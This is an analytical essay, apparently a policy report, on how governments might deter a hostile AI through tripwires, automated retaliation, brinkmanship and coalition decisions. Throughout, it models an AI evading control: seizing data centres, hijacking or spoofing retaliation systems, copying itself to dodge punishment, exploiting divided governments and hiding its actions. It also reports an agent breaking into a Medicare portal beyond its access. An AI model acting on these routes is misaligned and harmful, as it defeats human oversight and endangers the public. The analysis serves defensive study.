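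Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces deter poorly because their deaths do not guarantee a wider war and they are too weak to stop an attacker from quickly seizing what it wants. South Korea had about 500 American military advisers in June 1950, and the North invaded anyway. In survey experiments, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found only weak support for the idea that the deaths of American troops would make Americans demand war. Losses can also lead to withdrawal, as they did when the United States pulled its force out of Lebanon within months of a bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983.

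A tripwire leaves the decision about whether to respond with the same leaders, so an AI would have to predict how they would react to the deaths of the soldiers stationed there. The AI might also be able to avoid killing any soldiers. For example, soldiers at a data centre would not stop an AI from taking control of the centre's computers remotely.

Leaders can instead hand the decision to someone more likely to respond. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Eisenhower did so to allow retaliation if an attack had killed the president or cut off communications. The instructions were secret, so they could not deter an adversary who did not know about them. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent an attack because the Soviets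 have not yet announced it. An AI that could discover secret instructions could be deterred by them without an announcement.

Delegation makes a threat more credible only if the delegate is more willing to respond than the leader, and an accurate AI would predict the delegate's behavior too. A commander trained to follow a launch procedure might carry it out where a president would hesitate. But Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack in September 1983, judged the report to be a malfunction and told his superiors so. He was right, but the same judgment during a real attack could have delayed or prevented retaliation, and an AI that knew he was on duty could have taken that into account.

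### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is the closest that a state is known to have come to automatic nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

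Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that accounts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter too was secret during the Cold War. It was meant to ensure that the country could retaliate after losing its leaders, not to convince anyone that those leaders were resolute.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would make a threat more credible. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both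 versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

In the first study, 800 participants each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. Among them, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. Even so, 42% to 47% of participants supported crossing it, depending on the version.

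The second study, with about 1,060 participants, left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible, but the difference in people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The third study surveyed 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of a launch at about 39% for both versions.

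Oddly, automation made the MPs more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. Seeing both versions may also have led some MPs to guess what the study was about.

If the MPs had taken the description of the automated system literally, they should have considered a launch almost certain. Given the 39% figure, they must have doubted that the system would work as described or that the Russians would leave it alone. An AI with better information might have fewer doubts, or better reasons for them.

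In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call these effects meaningful but modest. They also raise a problem their experiments had set aside. A state would struggle to prove that it had automated its nuclear weapons, because publishing the code could show an enemy how to defeat it. If automation makes threats more credible, states also have a reason to pretend they have it. An AI that could look inside a government's systems would remove this difficulty for states that had automated their weapons and expose those that were bluffing.

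Few devices that bind a state's response in advance exist at present. Horowitz notes that the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation, and Horowitz expects the temptation to do so to be strongest for states that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike.

### Overrides, sabotage and false alarms

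Any government that automated its response would want a way to stop it, but an override would return the decision to the people whose resolve was in doubt. If officials have ten minutes to cancel a launch and the AI is 95% sure that they will, it puts the chance of a response at 5%, even if the machinery is perfectly reliable. The AI that gains 20 from crossing and loses 100 if the response comes would cross. To deter it, the government would have to make the override so slow or difficult that officials would fail to use it at least one time in five.

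The AI might also attack the device. Suppose it has a 60% chance of disabling the device and expects officials to cancel the response 60% of the time if the attack fails. The chance of a response is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, which is below the AI's break-even point of 20%. If the response would make the AI lose 1,000, a 2% chance would be enough, so even an unreliable doomsday machine could deter it.

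But a more destructive system is also more valuable to an AI that can take it over. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could use an automated launch system to start a war between their enemies. A hostile AI could do the same, or use the system to make threats of its own. Simple hardware with no connection to outside networks would be harder to hijack, but the AI might still feed false signals to the system's sensors.

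If a government removes the override from a device that responds automatically to an attack, its threat becomes more credible, but nobody can stop the device from responding to a false alarm. Suppose that without the device an AI would attack once every 20 years and do the state 50 units of harm each time. A device that prevented every attack would then prevent an average of 2.5 units of harm a year. If the response itself does the state 30 units of harm, the device is worth having as long as it goes off by mistake less than once in 12 years. If the response does 1,000 units of harm, as a nuclear one easily might, the device must go off by mistake less than once in 400 years. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported missile attacks at least three times.

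False alarms also weaken the threat, because they punish the AI when it has done nothing. If f is the chance that the system strikes an AI that has held back, the condition for deterrence becomes

(p − f) × L > G

Suppose an AI gains 20 by crossing a line and loses 100 if the state responds. A 30% chance of a response to crossing would normally deter it. But if it also faces a 15% chance of a response when it complies, crossing adds only 15 to its expected loss, less than the 20 it gains. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but by more than 13 points if it did not. At face value, these answers mean that automation gave NATO no additional reason to comply, although the participants did become more cautious.

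A government could reduce the harm from mistakes by automating a milder response, such as cutting the power to a cluster of data centres. If the state lost 8 from each cut, the device would be worth having even if it went off by mistake once every four years, provided it still prevented the attacks. But automation can only raise the chance of a response, not its severity, so it doesn't help when the response is too mild to deter even if it is certain.

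## Threats that leave the outcome to chance

A response severe enough to deter an AI may be one that no government would choose to carry out. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) argues that a state can still threaten to make a disaster more likely, even if it would never choose the disaster itself.

In one of Schelling's examples, two people are in a rowing boat and the first wants the second to row. If the first threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both, the second will not believe the threat. But the first can rock the boat so that it might tip over. The first does not fully control this danger, and the second can end it by rowing.

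Schelling also imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Each spin has a known chance of starting an all-out war, and the owner cannot stop the wheel until the other side gives in. If the chance is 1% a day, the total risk passes 20% on the 23rd day. The daily chance has to be small, because war might break out before the other side has time to comply.

### How much risk each side will run

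An AI that would gain 20 by crossing a red line and lose 100 in a disaster backs down if the risk of disaster is above 0.2. Suppose the state would lose 50 by giving way and a total of 200 in the disaster. It would never choose the disaster over giving way, so the AI can ignore a threat to cause one deliberately. But the state would run a risk of up to 0.25 to avoid giving way, because 0.25 × 200 = 50.

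Any risk between 0.2 and 0.25 therefore works. At 0.22, the AI would lose 22 on average by staying in the contest, which is more than the 20 it would gain. The state would lose 44 on average by holding out, which is less than the 50 it would lose by giving in. An AI that read the state accurately would know that the state was prepared to take this risk, and would back down. A deliberate response is worth carrying out only if the stake is above 200, but a threat of risk can work for any stake above 40.

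If the stake is only 30, the state will accept a risk of no more than 0.15, and the AI will stay in. The state could pretend that the stake was 50, but an AI that could read the stake would wait for the state to give way, even though it couldn't predict how a contest left to chance would turn out.

Even with a stake of 50, the range of workable risks can easily disappear. If the AI protected a fifth of what it could lose, its possible loss would fall to 80 and its break-even point would rise to 0.25. No risk would then be both high enough to deter the AI and low enough for the state to accept.

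The two sides also have to agree roughly on how large the risk is. Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved, uneven slope on which neither the person standing there nor anyone watching can tell exactly how likely a fall is. If the real risk is 0.22 but the AI estimates it at 0.15, the AI does not back down, and both sides face the 0.22 risk. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a discussion by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), Janice Gross Stein doubts that anyone can calculate such figures, because the use of nuclear weapons has no underlying probability distribution.

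If a threat fails, a small risk of disaster does less harm on average than a certain one. Suppose the state commits itself in advance, but the AI may cross anyway, perhaps because it has lost control of some of its copies. Committing to certain disaster is better than making no threat only if the threat fails less than a quarter of the time. If the state instead commits to a one-in-five chance of disaster, its expected loss from a failure is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 50 = 80, and the threat is worth making if it fails less than five times in eight. Schelling advises choosing the smallest risk that will still deter.

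### Powell's models and the speed of a conflict

The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of these contests, in which two states take turns choosing whether to back down or raise the risk. Each side's resolve is the largest risk it would run, which in the example is 0.25 for the state and 0.2 for the AI. If both sides know both figures, the less resolved one backs down immediately and there is no crisis. Crises occur when the sides are unsure of each other's limits, and the more resolved side does not always win them. A state that wrongly thought the AI would run a risk of 0.3 might give up something it could have kept, however well the AI understood the state.

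Military strength hardly matters in the standard models. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off between using more force and keeping risk low, which leaders have faced in some real crises.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, looks at how long the fighting lasts. In Schram's model, a conventional war can end in victory for either side or turn nuclear by accident, and wars between evenly matched sides last longest. If the defender's chance of winning a conventional war is p, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

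n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)])

where n is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n and α are both 1, the chance is 20% in an even contest. It is only about 8% if the attacker has a 90% chance of winning, because the war is likely to be over sooner. Schram suggests that this helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively instead of holding back.

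An AI that could seize a satellite network within minutes would leave little time for accidents. The state would have to create the risk after the seizure, to make the AI give the network back.

### What an AI could not predict

An AI that understood people perfectly still could not predict a physical random draw. It might know that a device triggered by radioactive decay had a 22% chance of responding, but not whether the device would respond this time. Ordinary software is easier to predict, because it usually produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value. In 2014 a gang won money from slot machines in St Louis by filming the machines and working out what they would do next.

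The state would also have to make the draw after the AI crossed the line. If the state made the draw beforehand and stored the result, an AI that found the file would know whether it could cross safely, and 78% of the time it could.

An undecided government can look random too. Schelling notes that a hurried decision may depend on who is present, which studies are complete and how forcefully particular advisers argue. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of responding when a certain adviser is in the capital and a 10% chance otherwise, and the adviser is there a third of the time. The average chance is about 23%, which would deter the AI if it knew nothing more. But an AI that knew the adviser's travel plans would wait until the adviser was away. If radioactive decay determined the response instead, waiting would not help, because no moment would be safer than another.

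Schelling warns against trying to keep an enemy guessing about one's motives. A government that says it may or may not respond, as it sees fit, admits that it still has a choice, and the enemy may conclude that the government would rather not respond.

Leaders would also struggle to act randomly on purpose, because people are bad at it. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that used patterns in a person's recent choices to predict which of two options they would pick next. It won 53% of 9,795 rounds, but random choices would have held it to about half. In a 2014 study at Zhejiang University in China, 360 students played rock-paper-scissors. They chose each option about a third of the time, but winners tended to repeat their choice and losers to change it. Practice seems to help, though leaders get none at retaliating. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta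 found in 2003 that professional footballers' penalty kicks were close to random.

### Leaders who seem mad

Other leaders have tried to frighten opponents by seeming erratic. In October 1969, as part of Nixon's "madman" strategy, eighteen American bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace and circled nearby. Pauly and McDermott explain why the strategy failed to impress North Vietnam. One of its senior diplomats later said that Nixon wanted to look unpredictable, but that the Vietnamese could see American troops going home and knew that his "stick" was getting smaller.

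A convincing reputation for madness may not help much either. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test of the theory. It used news reports to score how mad leaders seemed to others, and found that such a reputation harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. McManus later corrected a coding error that had affected all the main statistical results, but most of the conclusions held.

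In a 2025 talk, McManus said that seeming mad makes leaders' threats more credible but their promises of peace less credible, especially if their reputation for madness is very strong. This weakens the assurance that every threat needs. In Payne's simulated crises, the most erratic player, Gemini 3 Flash, won the fewest games.

An article from Tufts University summarises McManus's finding that madness can nonetheless help a leader who has extreme preferences or who seems mad about one issue. Such a leader is not really unpredictable, so an AI could learn which issue to avoid and act freely on others.

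### Whether anyone loses control

Schelling's argument depends on a disaster being possible even if nobody chooses it. Pauly and McDermott object that someone normally has to choose it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off in response. Soviet forces shot down another spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither incident led to war, because leaders could still decide what to do next. Pauly and McDermott therefore compare the brink to a cliff with ledges, where a climber who slips may land and try to climb back up.

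Powell argued in 1985 that if nobody would rationally take the final step, there is nothing to leave to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders may take that step out of anger, fear or overconfidence, and that an opponent cannot rule this out. This reply is less persuasive when the opponent is an AI that predicts leaders well. Suppose a crisis has a 40% chance of producing a serious accident. If the AI expects the leaders to escalate after fewer than half of such accidents, it puts the risk of disaster below 20% and does not back down.

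The AI still could not foresee exactly what accidents would happen, or what leaders would believe in the first few minutes. A president who believed a false report of an attack might order a response without realising there was a peaceful alternative. McDermott (2026) expects new weapons, including those that use AI, to make misperception and time pressure worse.

Leaders can also lose control of their own forces. Pauly and McDermott note that Indian commanders in Kashmir have provoked skirmishes with Pakistani troops without New Delhi's approval. An officer about whom the AI knew very little might then make the decisive choice. A conflict with an AI could also do great harm without anyone making a final decision to cause it, for instance if an attempt to cut off one group of data centres brought down a national power grid.

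However, some apparent losses of control were really choices. Hymans and colleagues recall the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that German leaders in July 1914 gave up trying to prevent war rather than losing control of events. In the same discussion, Joshua Rovner doubts that threatening to leave the outcome to chance gives a state much power over its opponent. Leaders tend to assume that an opponent's accidents are deliberate, and a state that relies on the danger of an accident shows that it is unwilling to act on purpose.

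These problems might matter less with an accurate AI. It could recognise a real accident, and it would already know that the state would not choose disaster. But the AI could also make accidents less likely, for example by warning the state that a radar was faulty. To deter the AI, the state would have to create danger faster than the AI could remove it.

### Why governments avoid lotteries

An actual lottery could meet Pauly and McDermott's objection, but only if a machine carried out the result. If an official had to carry it out and the draw came up "respond", the official would again have to choose between accepting a loss of 50 and causing one of 200. Automating the response, however, would bring the dangers of false alarms and sabotage.

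Governments do use lotteries for other purposes, such as choosing conscripts or deciding whose taxes to audit, but they can accept any result of those draws. A leader who installed a device with a 22% chance of starting a nuclear war would have to defend that figure to the public, and would be responsible if war broke out.

Schelling observes that governments dislike even admitting that a crisis might get out of hand, because this would draw attention to their capacity for errors and false alarms. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser call brinkmanship a myth because leaders so dislike losing control.

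A random chance of a milder response, such as cutting the power to one data centre, would be easier to accept. But the uncertainty would weaken a threat that may already be too mild to deter the AI.

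## Divided governments and slow coordination

On 29 August 2013, eight days after the sarin attack near Damascus, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria in principle. MPs rejected the motion by 285 to 272, and Britain did not attack. Cameron had not been bluffing, so an AI that read his resolve perfectly but considered nothing else would have expected British air strikes.

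One person rarely decides alone whether a government carries out a threat. A legislature may have to approve the response, an ally may have to lend its bases, and a company may have to switch off its own data centres. An AI that could predict how these institutions would act would look for the one most likely to refuse.

### Who has to agree

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as any person or body that has to agree before a government can change its policy. The constitution creates some of them, such as the American president, House and Senate. Others come from politics, such as the parties in a coalition. Because every veto player must prefer the new policy to the existing one, big changes are harder when there are many veto players, when their views are far apart, and when each is united internally.

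Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when more actors can veto it. He was writing about legislation, but the argument should also apply to retaliation, which is a departure from what a government is already doing. The number of constitutional vetoes is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a government to retaliate. Tsebelis counts Britain as having a single veto player, yet Cameron lost the 2013 Commons vote on military action in Syria, partly because some of his own MPs voted against him.

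An attack also changes what veto players would be accepting if they blocked a response. Suppose three bodies must all approve a response that would undo the attack but harm each of them by 30. If the attack had harmed them by 50, 40 and 10, the third body would refuse, but if it had harmed the third by 35, all three would agree. An AI that asked them before the attack how they felt about retaliation could get the wrong answer, as someone reading Washington's files in May 1950 would have.

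In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", because leaders also have to win approval at home for whatever they agree abroad. Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate rejected it. Putnam called this involuntary defection, since the leader means to keep the bargain but cannot. A threat can fail in the same way if the leader who made it cannot win approval at home to carry it out.

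Putnam also noted, following Schelling, that a leader can sometimes get better terms by pointing out that a difficult legislature will reject anything worse. Against an AI, this would help only if the AI needed the state to do something, such as pass a law or hand over control of a network, because the vetoes that block retaliation would then also block surrender. If the AI can take what it wants without the state's help, the vetoes benefit the AI by blocking retaliation.

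### The arithmetic of assent

Suppose a response needs the consent of several bodies, and each would independently agree with probability 0.8. The chance that all agree is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, with five bodies and 0.8⁸, or 0.17, with eight. An AI that gains 20 by crossing the line and loses 100 if the state responds breaks even when the chance of a response is 0.2. The state with five bodies would therefore deter it and the state with eight would not, even though each body in both states would probably agree to respond.

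In practice, government bodies do not decide independently, because they see the same news and often follow one another. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible, by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. By contrast, the Senate approved war against Iraq in January 1991 by only 52 to 47.

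One simple way to allow for this is to assume that the bodies sometimes all follow a shared opinion, which favours a response 80% of the time, and otherwise decide independently. The table shows the chance that every body agrees.

| Bodies that must agree | Always independent | Shared opinion one time in ten | Shared opinion half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 37% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 23% | 48% |
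| 12 | 7% | 14% | 43% |

If the eight bodies in the state share opinions even slightly, the probability that the state carries out its threat rises above the AI's break-even point. Multiplying the bodies' probabilities as if they were independent can therefore make a government look much less likely to act than it is, and an AI that made this mistake would cross lines it should have respected.

But an AI might be able to predict when the bodies will agree. Suppose five in eight provocations are clear, and each body would favour responding to them with probability 0.98. The rest are murky, and the probability is 0.5. Each body still favours responding 80% of the time on average, and the chance that all eight bodies do is 53%. That chance is 85% for a clear provocation and 0.4% for a murky one. The average would deter an AI that could not tell the two kinds apart, but an AI that could tell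 them apart would keep to murky provocations and might design them to split a coalition.

Having more decision-makers strengthens a threat when any one of them can respond alone. The United States, Britain and France each control their own nuclear weapons. If each had a 10% chance of responding to some act, no single one would deter the AI. But if they decided independently, the chance that at least one would respond would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is enough to deter it. NATO similarly argues that separate centres of decision complicate an opponent's calculations. The threat is weaker if the governments tend to agree, because three that always agreed would be no more likely to respond than one.

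### What an outsider could find out

According to Tsebelis, anyone who knows what the veto players want, what the existing policy is and who makes the proposals can predict the result quite well. But proposals usually come from a group, such as a cabinet or a legislative committee, whose exact position outsiders don't know. Tsebelis therefore mostly predicts whether policy can change much at all, which takes less information. Knowing that is often enough for an AI deciding whether to cross a line.

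Much of the evidence about a government's resolve is public. Legislators make speeches and cast recorded votes. Polls show how much support a response would have, and current models are good at forecasting average opinion. Budgets show whether a government has bought the means to respond and to withstand the consequences. For example, a threat to shut down part of the electricity grid is less believable if nobody has paid for backup power in the hospitals.

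Alliances publish many of their rules. NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, so one government can delay the rest. Its treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member decide what action is necessary. An AI could work out from these rules that a collective response needs every member's consent, then study the member with the strongest reasons to refuse.

An AI predicting an alliance's resolve would also have to account for whether the other members could get round one that was blocking a decision. Early in 2003 Belgium, France and Germany held up NATO's planning to defend Turkey in case of a war with Iraq. After about a month the allies moved the decision to a committee on which France did not sit. Belgium and Germany then gave way, and the planning went ahead.

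The AI could also use leaks and stolen documents to learn what officials think in private. This may be most useful where the public record is misleading, such as when a minister publicly defends a threat after arguing against it in cabinet. Ordinary intelligence services look for the same things, but an AI could read everything continually.

### Whether open opposition weakens a threat

Quincy Wright, in *A Study of War* (1942), thought this openness leaves democracies bad at making threats, because autocracies can hide their divisions. Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, argues that openness also has benefits. An opposition party wants to win elections, so it gains by opposing the government's threat if a war would be unpopular. Its opposition warns the foreign rival that the government may not carry out the threat. If a war would be popular, the party does better to support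 the threat so that the government doesn't get all the credit. Because the party has no wish to help the government bluff, its support is good evidence that the threat is real.

Suppose that, of the hundred governments that have each drawn a red line against the AI, only ten would respond if it were crossed. With only 10% of the threats real, the AI would normally cross every line. But suppose opposition parties support nine of the ten real threats and 27 of the 90 bluffs. Of the 36 threats with support, 25% are real, so the AI holds back from all 36. Opposition support has made nine real threats effective, along with 27 bluffs.

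If 30 of the hundred governments would respond, an AI that didn't know which threats the opposition backed would respect all hundred lines. With the same rates of support, oppositions back 27 real threats and 21 bluffs, and the AI still respects those 48 lines. But only 3 of the other 52 governments would respond, so it crosses all 52 of their lines. Open opposition therefore helps governments whose threats would otherwise seem empty and exposes those that were safe only because enough others would respond.

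Using data on more than 170 countries and roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984, Schultz estimates that becoming a democracy makes a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force, and finds that targets resist democratic threats less often. In four British crises, including those over the Rhineland in 1936 and Suez in 1956, ministers expected the opposition's criticism to make a threat less believable. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* uses a different model and also finds that electoral competition can reveal a government's private information to its rival.

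Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found surprisingly weak statistical evidence that democracies make more credible threats than other states. The data sets researchers had mostly used contained few threats of any kind and few successful ones by democracies, and they did not properly measure whether a threat had worked. Downes and Sechser built a data set for the purpose and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states'.

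Downes and Sechser's result is a serious problem for the claim that democracies in general are more credible. It is less damaging to the claim that a democracy is more credible when its opposition agrees, because averaging over all democratic threats could hide a difference between threats the opposition supports and threats it opposes. That difference is hard to test because governments that expect opposition tend not to make threats, so Schultz (2001) relies on case studies in *Credibility undermined*. Downes and Sechser's data also cover compellence, which may work differently from deterrence.

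Credibility also varies among democracies. Potter and Baum find that threats are more credible from countries with both a robust opposition and widespread media, because voters in other countries may not notice when their leader backs down. An AI would notice, but that would not create an audience cost for the leader.

If the AI could already read a government's resolve, it would learn little from the opposition's support, just as it would learn little from a sunk cost. But Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, assume that an opposition also controls some political resources and can use them to limit what the government does. A response is less likely if the opposition can block its funding, and more likely if the opposition has promised its votes. Even an AI that read resolve perfectly would have to take both into account.

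### Whether a group is easier to predict than a leader

Large groups are in one respect easier to forecast than a single leader, because individual surprises tend to cancel out. If one leader has a 60% chance of choosing to respond, an AI that predicts a response will be wrong 40% of the time. If 101 legislators each have a 60% chance of voting for a response, and they vote independently, a majority will vote for it about 98% of the time.

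Unexpected votes by legislators do not always cancel out, because the same speech or party meeting can sway many of them at once. On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament voted on whether to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The governing party held about two thirds of the seats, and its leaders had asked for approval. The motion failed by three votes, with 264 in favour, 250 against and 19 abstentions, because it needed a majority of those present. American ships carrying an army division's equipment were already waiting off the Turkish coast.

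A group can also be hard to predict even if every member is predictable. Suppose three ministers are choosing between a strike, sanctions and waiting, and rank the options as follows.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Strike | Sanctions | Wait |
| Foreign affairs | Sanctions | Wait | Strike |
| Finance | Wait | Strike | Sanctions |

Suppose three leaders decide by majority vote and, by two votes to one, prefer a strike to sanctions, sanctions to waiting, and waiting to a strike. If they first choose between a strike and sanctions and then compare the winner with waiting, they will wait. If they start with sanctions and waiting, they will strike. An AI that knew all three leaders' rankings would still need to know who was setting the order of the votes, and that person might decide only minutes beforehand.

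When everyone has to agree to a response, inaction is much easier to predict than action. An AI that is 95% sure one ally will refuse can put the chance of a collective response at 5% or less without studying the others. To predict a response with the same confidence, it would have to be right about every party involved. So an AI would often find a divided alliance easier to predict than a single leader. But it would find a legislature with a narrow majority, or a cabinet that has not settled its agenda, harder to predict than a single leader.

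### Deciding too late

A state that takes a month to respond may still be able to punish an AI, but the AI can use that month to reduce the harm. Suppose five bodies have to agree, so that the chance of a response is 33% and the AI's expected loss is 33. If the AI can halve the loss from a response by copying itself elsewhere while they deliberate, its expected loss falls to 16, which is low enough for it to cross the state's red line.

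Some delay comes from establishing who carried out an attack. On 12 September 2001 NATO's members agreed that the previous day's attacks would count as an attack on all of them, provided the attacks had been directed from abroad. They confirmed that this condition was met on 2 October, nearly three weeks later. This is the only time the alliance has invoked its mutual defence clause, and nobody seriously opposed it.

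Attribution was also the main difficulty in a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work with China to lock down networks. Such cooperation would hardly be possible during a military mobilisation against China.

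In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. They wanted to counterattack but did not know how. They also wanted channels to allies and to China, but thought these would be difficult to set up in time. They wanted a detailed response plan too, which they said the United States did not have. Some participants were former senior officials, but one of the four groups was almost entirely analysts. The scenario also fixed the one-week gap in advance, so the exercise shows what the participants thought they lacked but not how long a real government would take.

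European officials had similar trouble in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). At sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. The government also had a reason to hesitate, because it had publicly backed the model's developer and acting against the developer would have meant admitting a mistake. An AI acting for itself would presumably be harder to identify than the human criminals in this exercise.

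In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) found from two exercises that policymakers knew much less than researchers about losing control of an AI. A minister who first has to be persuaded that this is possible is less likely to agree in time.

### The Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows how long a government can go without knowing that it has a decision to make. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health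 insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

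The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. The government was responsible for nine of those days and OpenAI for the other 83. Faster coordination in Canberra would have made little difference, because for most of that time only people at OpenAI, a foreign company, could have reported the breach. Information Age also reports that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

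The case did not test deterrence, because nobody had threatened the agent, and it appears to have been pursuing a task it had been given, not a goal of its own. But the state noticed nothing until the developer wrote to it, which shows why the calculation of p should include detection. If a response needs the consent of five bodies and all five agree 33% of the time, the state also has to notice the act and identify the culprit at least 61% of the time to keep the overall chance of a response above 0.2.

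### Agreed plans and standing authority

One remedy is to obtain consent before a crisis. If five of eight bodies have firmly agreed to a response plan, only three still have to decide, and the chance of a response rises from 17% to 51%. An AI would also assess how firm those agreements were. If each of the five had a 10% chance of reneging, the chance of a response would fall to 30%, which is still enough to deter the AI in the example.

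The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as a national crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm or signs that an AI is strategically hiding what it does, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the system. Such a scale would save time only if governments had also agreed what each level allowed them to do. An AI that hid its actions well might keep the official level at 2 while the real situation was much worse.

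*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes matching responses to types of incident. Accidents would trigger automatic circuit breakers, and an AI working against its controllers would face gradually escalating measures. Officials would have to tell accidents from hostility, and participants in the RAND exercise said they lacked a good way to do that. One participant in a 2025 Institute for Security and Technology exercise doubted that any plan could cover every possible scenario.

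A coalition could also stop requiring unanimity. If each of eight members has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of a response is 17% when all must agree, 50% when seven are enough, 80% when six are enough and 94% when five are enough. Lowering the threshold does not help when most members oppose the threat. If each member has a 30% chance of agreeing, at least five will agree only about 6% of the time. NATO is unlikely to give up consensus, but its members can still act in smaller groups, as they often have.

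A rule that the response goes ahead unless someone objects may change very little. If a single objection can stop the response, all eight members must still be willing to let it happen. The rule helps mainly with members who are reluctant to vote for a response but would not block one.

Legislatures can instead give a leader standing authority to act. A 1973 law requires American presidents who send forces into hostilities to notify Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them within about 60 days unless Congress approves. In practice this lets a president respond first and seek consent later. Like delegation and automation, standing authority reduces delay by removing people from the decision who might have stopped a mistake. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those behind the 11 September attacks, but presidents were still using that authorisation more than a decade later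 against Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001.

Legislatures would probably grant such authority more readily for mild measures, such as cutting the power to a domestic data centre. Mild measures also need fewer people's consent, since a national government may be able to order the power cut alone. If the AI also runs in three other countries, their governments and the companies that own the machines have to agree too. An AI could therefore partly choose how many parties can veto a response by choosing where to run.

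## Testing red lines below the point of retaliation

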